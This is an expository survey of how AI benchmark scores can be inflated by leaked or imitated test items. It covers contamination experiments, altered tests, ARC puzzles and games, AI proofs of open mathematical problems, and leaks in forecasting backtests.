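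Test questions in training data can also still affect a model after their effect on its scores seems to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put five copies of two tests, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP, near the start of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. They then gave both kinds of model the same post-training on clean practice problems, and a gap of about two to four points returned in nearly every case.

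After post-training by fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models did better only on the leaked tests. After post-training with reinforcement learning, they also did better on related tests that had not leaked, though by a smaller amount. The gaps are small, and the reported margins of error don't include differences between training runs.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that heavy contamination can reverse the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made the test solutions more probable for models previously trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but less probable for models trained on more. This is probably because fine-tuning overwrote memorised solutions faster than it improved the models' mathematics.

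### Models whose training data are secret

The effect of a leak thus depends on the number of copies, their wording, the size of the model, the format of the test and what the model trained on afterwards. When a model's training data is secret, an outsider knows little about these factors and cannot train an otherwise identical model without the leaked questions for comparison. Experiments that plant test questions show what a given exposure would do, but not whether it took place. They also use much smaller models than the leading ones. The largest here had 31 billion parameters, and Singh only fine-tuned it.

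*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers plant a few test questions at known rates in every training run. Developers can then compare the model's behaviour on questions it has certainly seen with its behaviour on others, and use the difference to estimate which further questions leaked and what the model would have scored without the leaks.

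Wei and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of eight-billion-parameter models, with one clean and one contaminated model in each pair. As few as ten planted examples were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors. These detectors were nearly perfect for questions the model had seen 64 or 256 times, but little better than guessing for questions it had seen once. Removing the leaked questions does not always correct the score. If the hardest questions leaked, the remaining ones are too easy, and the developer also has to estimate how the model would have done on the removed questions.

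Outsiders have to use public information and a model's answers to infer whether it was trained on the test questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, audited six models this way, but calculated the gain in score from exposure with a fixed formula instead of measuring it.

Song, An and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, propose an audit that needs no training data. One copy of a model, the "router", reads a test question and passes it on to another copy, the "worker", which answers without seeing the original. In the baseline condition, a single router passes on the question as fully as it can. In the noisy conditions, one to nine routers each delete part of the question, reword the rest and add irrelevant material, and the worker receives all their versions together. Song and colleagues argue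 that damaged questions should not consistently produce better answers than intact ones, and that if they do, the fragments have probably triggered a memory of the test.

Twelve models answered 100 multiple-choice questions. Five models beat their baseline with one noisy router, and ten did with eight routers. A model counted as beating its baseline if it got at least one more question right, so about half would do so by luck. The chance of ten or more out of 12 is about 2%, but ten was the highest count in nine conditions. The changes in individual answers are harder to attribute to luck. With nine routers, 180 answers across all the models went from wrong to right and 116 went from right to wrong.

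This improvement may not come from memory. Each of the nine routers processes the question, and together they may clarify it or hint at the answer, whereas the baseline has only one router. A fairer baseline would use nine routers that all pass on the question faithfully. Song and colleagues also did not plant questions in the training data or run the audit on questions the models could not have seen. If nine noisy routers helped just as much with newly written questions, contamination could not be the reason.

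## New and altered versions of tests that models have seen

An outsider who cannot search a model's training data can still change the test. If the new version requires the same reasoning as the old one, a model that reasons should do about equally well on both, and a model that relied on stored items should do worse on the new one. For example, the list version of `is_prime` does worse when the test uses 37 instead of 29. With most tests, though, a change also makes the reasoning slightly easier or harder.

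### Lost memory and added difficulty

Take the problem "Anna has 27 marbles and buys 62 more. How many does she have?", whose answer is 89. A tester could change it in several ways:

- Write a new problem of the same difficulty, such as one about passengers on a bus.
- Keep the wording but change the names or numbers, so that Omar has 34 marbles and buys 51.
- Change a rule. In base nine, for example, 27 + 62 = 100.
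- Change the notation. In Roman numerals, XXVII + LXII = LXXXIX.

Changing the numbers hardly affects the difficulty if the new ones are about as large as the old ones. Adding in base nine requires an unfamiliar way of carrying, but it makes a memorised answer easy to recognise. For example, 89 can't be a base-nine answer because base nine has no digit 9. Roman numerals are harder to add, but a model that recognised the problem could translate the stored answer.

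The tester can estimate how much of a drop in score comes from added difficulty by giving both versions to people who have seen neither. Suppose a model's score falls from 90% to 75%, while people's scores fall from 90% to 82%. If people and models find the same changes hard, added difficulty accounts for 8 of the 15 points, and the other 7 may come from the model having memorized the original test. The tester can also compare the model with one trained before the original test existed. The older model is probably more similar to the tested model than people are, but it is usually weaker, and a model that scores 10% on the original version has little room to fall.

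A model that scores as well on new questions as on ones it has seen may still have been specially prepared for the test. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of murder mysteries from a benchmark raised its score on the benchmark's other mysteries as much as on the duplicated ones.

### School mathematics

Two 2024 studies made variants of GSM8K, the public set of school mathematics problems. For one of them, GSM1k, researchers at Scale AI had people write more than 1,000 new problems in the same style. Some models did worse on the new set, by up to 8% according to *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a gap. The Scale AI researchers had checked that people solved the old and new problems at similar rates, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain the larger gaps.

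GSM-Symbolic, a paper by researchers at Apple, turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in different names and numbers. Every model tested did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In a problem about how many kiwis someone had picked over three days, the remark was that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five. This is a serious error, but it isn't evidence of memorisation, because the altered problem requires the solver to decide which facts matter and the original did not.

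Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question does not make it harder for a person. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2024 finding that reordering lowered models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 13%. A model that had memorised "the answer is C" would lose points this way, but so would one that tended to choose options in certain positions.

Newer models have long since surpassed the ones in these studies. Researchers testing 2026 models have made larger changes, either to the language a model must answer in or to the whole form of the task.

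### Easy programs in rare languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. They asked models to solve the problems in five *esoteric* languages, which programmers invent as curiosities. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. A Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. Brainfuck has eight commands, which act on a long row of memory cells. On the code-sharing site GitHub, 684,596 projects are labeled "Python", 2,028 are labeled "Brainfuck" and 11 are labeled "Shakespeare".

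The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, where models were given the documentation, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, solving 11.2% of the problems in Befunge-98, whose programs run in two dimensions across a grid. It was allowed up to five attempts, with error messages after each. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, or any outside the easiest 20 in the other esoteric languages. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

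The collapse may instead reflect how hard these languages are to write, regardless of practice. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone would not produce such a collapse, because models solve olympiad mathematics and even open research problems, and also do well in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. But models that can solve hard problems may still have trouble writing Brainfuck, where adding two numbers can mean reading them one character at a time and keeping track of which cell holds which digit. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that settling the cause would take an invented language, with its complexity held fixed and the amount of training on it varied.

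One of the authors wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only the documentation and an interpreter, the program that runs the code. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it doesn't give a human success rate to compare with the models' scores.

A follow-up found a large effect of test conditions. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, kept the 80 problems and four of the languages, but let models work as agents. An agent could run its programs as often as it liked and keep its files from one problem to the next. It had three chances to submit each solution, and learned only how many of six hidden tests had passed. The table compares the average scores with those on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing bugs in real software:

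| Model | Four esoteric languages | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often avoided writing code by hand. For Brainfuck, they wrote a Python program that generated the code, using named variables to keep track of the cells. On one problem, Opus 4.6 submitted a handwritten program of 1,884 characters, which failed, then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, GPT-5.4's score on the Brainfuck problems fell from 79 out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27.

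GPT-5.4 solved at most 6.2% of the Brainfuck problems in the original experiment. Working as an agent, it later solved 36% by hand and almost all of them with a generator. Brainfuck was equally rare in its training data each time, so most of the original gap reflects what the model could do under those conditions, not that it had no way to solve the problems. But tools did not help every agent. Coding agents in the first version of the study scored at most 13.8% on Brainfuck, according to the EsoLang-Bench website, and Kimi K2.5 solved only 5% with the later set-up.

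Written advice to use a generator was not enough either, as Sonnet 4.6 solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems with it. When the researchers instead supplied a library of general-purpose code for building generators, with no solutions in it, Sonnet 4.6 solved 64. Haiku 4.5 went from 4 to 7.

These results are good evidence that the strongest agents can learn the rules of a language they have rarely seen. They are weaker evidence that the agents can work out how to solve the problems, because an agent that writes its solution in Python first may be recalling a standard method, such as one for finding a greatest common divisor, and reasoning only about how to translate it.

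### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, the same six models all scored between 73% and 80%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that mainstream benchmarks understate real differences between models. But the scores could also be close because the models are equally good at repairing Python projects.

In February 2026, OpenAI judged that the SWE-bench Verified benchmark had lost its value and gave up on it. Its reasons, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

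Leaked problems and narrow tests make each other worse. If a test accepts only the function name that the human programmer chose, a model that remembers the original repair can pass, but one that solves the problem independently will probably fail. As scores rise, a larger share of the unsolved problems are likely to have faulty tests, so further progress may depend more on memory than on skill. Replacing leaked problems with new ones would not help if the new tests were equally narrow.

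### ARC's private puzzles

The designers of the ARC tests tried from the start to avoid leaked items. Official scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use coloured-grid puzzles, come from unpublished puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 *semi-private* puzzles, which the organisers send to companies' models over the internet, and 120 fully private ones for an annual contest in which entries run offline.

Keeping the puzzles private prevents a model from storing their answers. However, Chollet and colleagues argued in January 2026 that models can overfit even to puzzles they have never seen, if these are too similar to the public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains how this could happen:

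1. A developer asks a model to invent more puzzles like the public ones.
2. The model solves them, and a program checks the solutions.
3. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions, and repeats the process.

When a model has trained on millions of puzzles, a private puzzle is likely to resemble one of them, which leaves the model little to work out. This is the *shallow generalisation* seen with the murder mysteries, on a larger scale.

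Chollet and colleagues believe that models have been exposed to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, by accident or on purpose. Their published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code. They admit that this does not show how much the exposure raised its score. Some exposure is intended, since the public training puzzles exist to teach the format and the basic ideas.

The best contest entry solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Stored answers cannot explain the rise, but practice on similar puzzles might explain part of it. The 2025 winners had already relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles.

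### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but no instructions or stated goal. It has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, and published only 25 of the 135 games. Its check that the games differed from one another applied the idea of description length to the test instead of the test-taker. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

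The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

The scoring also takes efficiency into account. For each completed level, a player earns approximately

(actions a person needed / actions the player needed)²

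so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, finishing only the first at human speed earns 1/15 of the marks.

In March 2026, the best model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model could get this score by finishing only the first level of one game in 13, at human speed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

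By the autumn the best models had almost perfect scores. The table shows a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
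| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small had similar scores on the puzzles but were 70 points apart on the games. This gap is consistent with Inkling's puzzle score coming partly from practice with the format. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles do not, so a model could solve the puzzles by reasoning and still fail at the games.

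### Which help is allowed

Part of the rise came from changes in how the models took the test. A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol could also keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first.

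ARC Prize then began to report results with both harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that preserves reasoning. With the second harness, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This harness seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because the people who set the baseline could remember their own reasoning. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions.

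Other kinds of help would amount to special-casing. The foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves that people had made, which is a lookup table. A less extreme case is a harness that researchers at Duke University developed using three of the public games. On one game that the researchers had no access to, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another the score stayed at 0.0%. The strategy carried over to some unseen games and not to others, which contradicts the foundation's conclusion that such gains do not carry over to unseen games.

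The Decoder reports that Chollet rules out harnesses that "contain knowledge about the benchmark format" but accepts general settings that any customer can use. This criterion, which depends on where the knowledge came from, is harder to apply to a model than to a harness, because anyone can read a harness's code, while a model may have gained the same knowledge in training. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it did. One check is whether the improvement extends to a different test. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by another designer, Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. This suggests that its general ability at such games had improved less than its ARC-AGI-3 score implied.

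The test games could also leak. The official scores come from the semi-private games, which the foundation sends to companies' servers whenever it tests a model, and it acknowledges a small risk that the games leak this way. The contest prevents this kind of leak because entries run offline on games that only a small group has seen. Faisal reports that the winning entry scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

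These contest results are the strongest evidence in the ARC series that a system can find unfamiliar rules from its own experiments. They do not show that a model would do so without preparation, because the entrants designed their systems for this kind of game. The general models' near-perfect scores have less of that weakness, but readers have to trust more that the games did not leak and that developers did not train on many imitations.

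### Whether prior knowledge should count against a model

All this assumes that a score is less impressive if the model had prepared for that kind of task. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes this assumption, since it discounts skill that comes from prior knowledge. Chollet and colleagues go further, saying that AI models can reason only where they have enough knowledge, while human reasoning has no such limit.

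The contrast between reasoning and prior knowledge is overdrawn. Someone who has never studied algebra cannot reason through an algebraic proof. An experienced doctor may recognise in seconds an illness that a student has to work out, but we wouldn't conclude that the doctor reasons less well. The ARC tests also assume some basic knowledge, and their designers leave out words and cultural symbols because people who knew them would have an advantage.

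The agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code also relied on what they already knew. They still had to see that Python was useful, build the generator and correct its mistakes, because knowing Python did not give them the answer. Subtracting that knowledge from their score would penalise them for solving the problem sensibly. Chollet and colleagues accept part of this point. They call the progress of reasoning models genuine and say that the models can adapt to tasks somewhat outside what they know.

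How much a model's preparation matters depends on what the score is for. A company that wants bugs fixed in ordinary Python projects has no reason to mind if the model learned from a million similar repairs, provided that the company's own bugs were not among the test items. For a company whose own programming language appears nowhere in public code, the same score is a poor guide. In the table of six coding agents, Kimi K2.5 was within three points of Claude Opus 4.6 on the familiar software but more than 75 points behind it in the unfamiliar languages.

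## Problems whose answers nobody knew

Keeping a test secret works only until someone leaks its items or trains a model on close imitations. Nobody yet knows the answers to open problems in mathematics or questions about future events, so nobody can leak those answers or, in Worrall's terms, have used them to build the system.

By itself, a correct answer to an open problem is weak evidence of reasoning. Many open problems ask whether a statement is true, and a coin toss would get about half of those right. A long, correct proof is much better evidence, because guessing is very unlikely to produce one.

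### An algorithm that experts did not expect

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 3 and 4 do. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. All-pairs shortest paths means finding the shortest distance between every pair of points in a network, and the usual methods take about n³ steps for n points. After decades of very small improvements, computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no algorithm can lower either exponent, and used them to argue that many other problems are hard too.

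*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. The hypotheses ruled out even improvements this small. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% below n², so the first algorithm has no practical use yet.

Claude found the central algorithm while working on something else. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, which are secure only if a related network problem is hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem. It wrote 16 million tokens, roughly 12 million words, with no human input.

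Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September. They worked out why it succeeds, simplified and strengthened it, and replaced one part with results that other researchers had published. They also derived consequences, including a version of the algorithm that answers questions it does not receive in advance. After they finished the paper, another Anthropic model translated the main results into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

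Many researchers regarded the paper's central problem as one of the most reliably hard in their field, so repeating the literature from memory would have led the model to the wrong answer, that no such algorithm existed.

### A conjecture about corners and edges

A *polytope* is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, such as a square or a cube. Its *diameter* is the largest number of edges needed to get from one corner to another by the shortest route, which is three for a cube. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions, which for a cube is 6 − 3 = 3. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5%. Researchers turned to the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, the weaker claim that the diameter stays below some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and the number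 of dimensions.

The question matters for the textbook simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems by moving from corner to corner. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to prove or disprove the conjecture. According to Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, most researchers would not have bet on either outcome.

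On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 57-page disproof by an internal model, which describes a family of polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. The smallest has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a figure Huiberts got from an AI model, so nobody can inspect one of these shapes directly and people have to rely on the proof. Huiberts had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Kalai reported that a colleague was planning an online seminar to study the proof.

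Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose what it asked the model to do, how much computing the model used or how much people steered it. The Lean certificate is good evidence that the conjecture is false, but it does not provide any of this information. The 3SUM paper is better evidence of what a model can do alone.

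### The cheapest way to connect a network

Suppose an engineer knows the price of each possible cable between pairs of towns and wants to connect all the towns as cheaply as possible. The solution is a *minimum spanning tree*. Since the 1990s, algorithms that make random choices have been able to find one in time proportional to the number of possible cables. For decades, nobody knew whether an algorithm could do this without random choices.

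Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such an algorithm on 23 November. According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. Unlike with the Hirsch disproof, three experts had followed the argument before they published it. Other researchers soon cited their work. One citing paper, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), also had help from OpenAI's models and came with Lean files for its own shortest-path results.

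An open problem can serve as this kind of test only until someone publishes a solution. On the day Khanna and colleagues posted their paper, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture in algebra, and OpenAI released another proof later that day. The two proofs give different numerical bounds, which suggests that OpenAI did not simply copy Anthropic's. A model that proves the conjecture next year may be reciting one of these published proofs.

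### When the conclusion was known but the formal proof was not

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote that proof in 11 days.

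A model could have memorised that the theorem is true and how the human proof goes, because mathematicians have explained both many times, but it could not have memorised the complete formal proof, because nobody had written one. Mathematicians leave out steps that other experts can fill in, while Lean rejects a proof with any gap. The formal proof is therefore evidence that the agents could fill in a very large number of missing steps correctly, but not that they could have found the overall argument themselves, as Claude did for 3SUM.

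A Lean check can also leave a gap, as a set of tests can. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to make sure that this statement means what mathematicians intend. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof by Anthropic's models that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. A reader who trusts the checker only has to examine the final statement and the definitions it depends on, which are far shorter.

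### Known methods and long searches

A model can use known methods to find an answer that nobody had stored. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths into a question about triangles in a network. Answering that question amounts to multiplying two tables of numbers and reading a few entries of the result. In 1982 Don Coppersmith published a fast way to compute all the entries, using an identity that Arnold Schönhage had published a year earlier. Claude's algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips the operations that affect only unwanted entries.

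Most of the ingredients and the general idea were therefore old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Most known identities do not work well here, but a new analysis showed that Schönhage's has a structure that makes many operations unnecessary.

Combining known methods is a poor objection to a model's proof, just as it would be to a human mathematician's. A lookup table cannot combine its entries into a new algorithm. The result is weaker evidence on the separate question of whether models can come up with new concepts.

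Long search is harder to rule out as an explanation. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample to an 87-year-old conjecture, and The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg, who was unimpressed. He considers finding a counterexample a very different achievement from finding a proof, and he expects AI to be good at it. A program that can test each candidate quickly can try huge numbers of them with little understanding of why one works.

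This explanation doesn't fit the Hirsch disproof well. Its counterexamples are far too large for any program to test, so the model had to prove that they have the required diameters. A proof checker also gives a search only limited help. Lean accepts every valid step, including the many that lead nowhere, so something else has to pick out the useful ones. Still, a system that can automatically discard invalid attempts can make many more attempts than a person could.

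### How tests on past events leak their answers

Forecasts can be checked without a proof, because events eventually show whether they were right. But waiting takes months, so researchers often run a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how backtests can leak the answers to the model.

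The choice of questions alone can reveal an answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 reuses a question from 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so "no" is the only answer the tester could have confirmed by 2025. A dataset of questions settled by January 2024 included one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be "yes", since nobody could have confirmed a "no" so early. Early settlement revealed the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and 10% of those in another.

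Questions that researchers generate from news reports have a different bias, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand. Even simple classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset right. Many questions in the earlier study of consistency checks also came from news articles.

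Search tools also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from before that month. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. A subtler leak comes from ranking, because the search engine uses newer data to order pages that may themselves be old. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

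The stated end of a model's training data is not a reliable boundary either. GPT-4o officially had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month. It may have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as the boundary and including only questions where any of the possible answers could have been confirmed by now. They show that readers cannot rule out that leaks inflated the published scores, but they do not prove that this happened.

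### Live forecasting contests

A live contest avoids these leaks because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasters answer. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

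| Period | Bot team's score | Significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The teams may still differ in skill, since the sample may be too small to reveal a real difference. Individual professionals took the top four places, ahead of every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the comparison between the two teams is weak evidence about AI forecasters in general.

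The bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. On 20 August a bot called laertes was leading, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) by de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. The news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that no AI had won before.

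First place is weaker evidence than a good average, because a contest can reward gambling. Suppose one election will decide the answers to 20 questions, and each party has an even chance of winning. A forecaster who honestly answers 50% every time gets a Brier score of 0.25. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win gets either a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who had chosen answers to improve the chance of winning.

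Bots can also copy people's forecasts. They cannot look up a future outcome, but they may find the current odds on a prediction market, and the average of many people's forecasts is usually better than most of the individual ones. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest giving every system the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the system improves on it. A bot that copies a good forecast has information but relies on other people's reasoning, whereas a forecaster can pass a calibration test with no information at all.

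### Ability confined to one field

Solving an open problem in mathematics does not show that a model reasons equally well about other things. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index of mathematics tests but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on the software engineering index.

Epoch AI found a larger contrast when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, whereas these tasks require a model to gather context, use tools and produce work that meets the standard Epoch expects of people. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met that standard on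 any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model behind the spanning-tree algorithm, averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index.

On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures of judgement on tasks with no proof to check, which suggests that models reason best where they can verify their answers. But the tasks depend on one organisation's standards and habits, so a capable newcomer might fail some of them too. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

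### The attempts that nobody reports

Companies announce the problems that their models solve and have little reason to list the rest. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that some of them had Lean certificates and that people had understood almost none of the proofs. The success rate would be 37% if the models had tried 1,000 problems and 0.4% if they had tried 100,000. Neither rate would cast doubt on a correct proof or suggest that the model had stored it, but the lower one would mean that the models solve new problems far less reliably.

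Forecasting contests have less of this problem because they score forecasters on a common set of questions. For mathematics, Epoch AI publishes a list of open problems and marks which remain unsolved. One entry, *The Hirsch Conjecture in Dimension 4*, concerns Hirsch's original limit for four-dimensional shapes. The smallest known counterexample has 19 dimensions, and the four-dimensional case was still open in August 2026. OpenAI's disproof three months later uses extremely large shapes and does not settle the four-dimensional case.

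## Examining how an answer was produced

An unsolved problem has no stored answer, but a correct solution does not show how the system solved the problem. Nobody can read a language model's method from its code, so researchers examine the rule the model gives for its answer, or the computation inside the model.

### The rules behind correct grids

ConceptARC is a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1, but easier, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three leading models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model for the finished grid and the rule in words, and compared the results with people's answers from a 2023 study.

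They then sorted the rules by hand into three classes. In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects, and the three models gave one rule of each kind:

- *Intended* rules use the concept that the designers had in mind. Claude removed the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and kept those in between.
- *Unintended* rules fit the examples for some other reason. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two.
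- *Incorrect* rules do not fit the examples. o3 removed every shape of the smallest size.

Gemini's rule produced a wrong grid, but an unintended rule can also produce the right one. In another puzzle, the correct answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude looked for the least common numbers and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be correct.

The models received each puzzle once as a grid of numbers and once as an image. The table gives the results with moderate reasoning effort and access to the programming language Python:

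| Model | Text: correct grids | Text: correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
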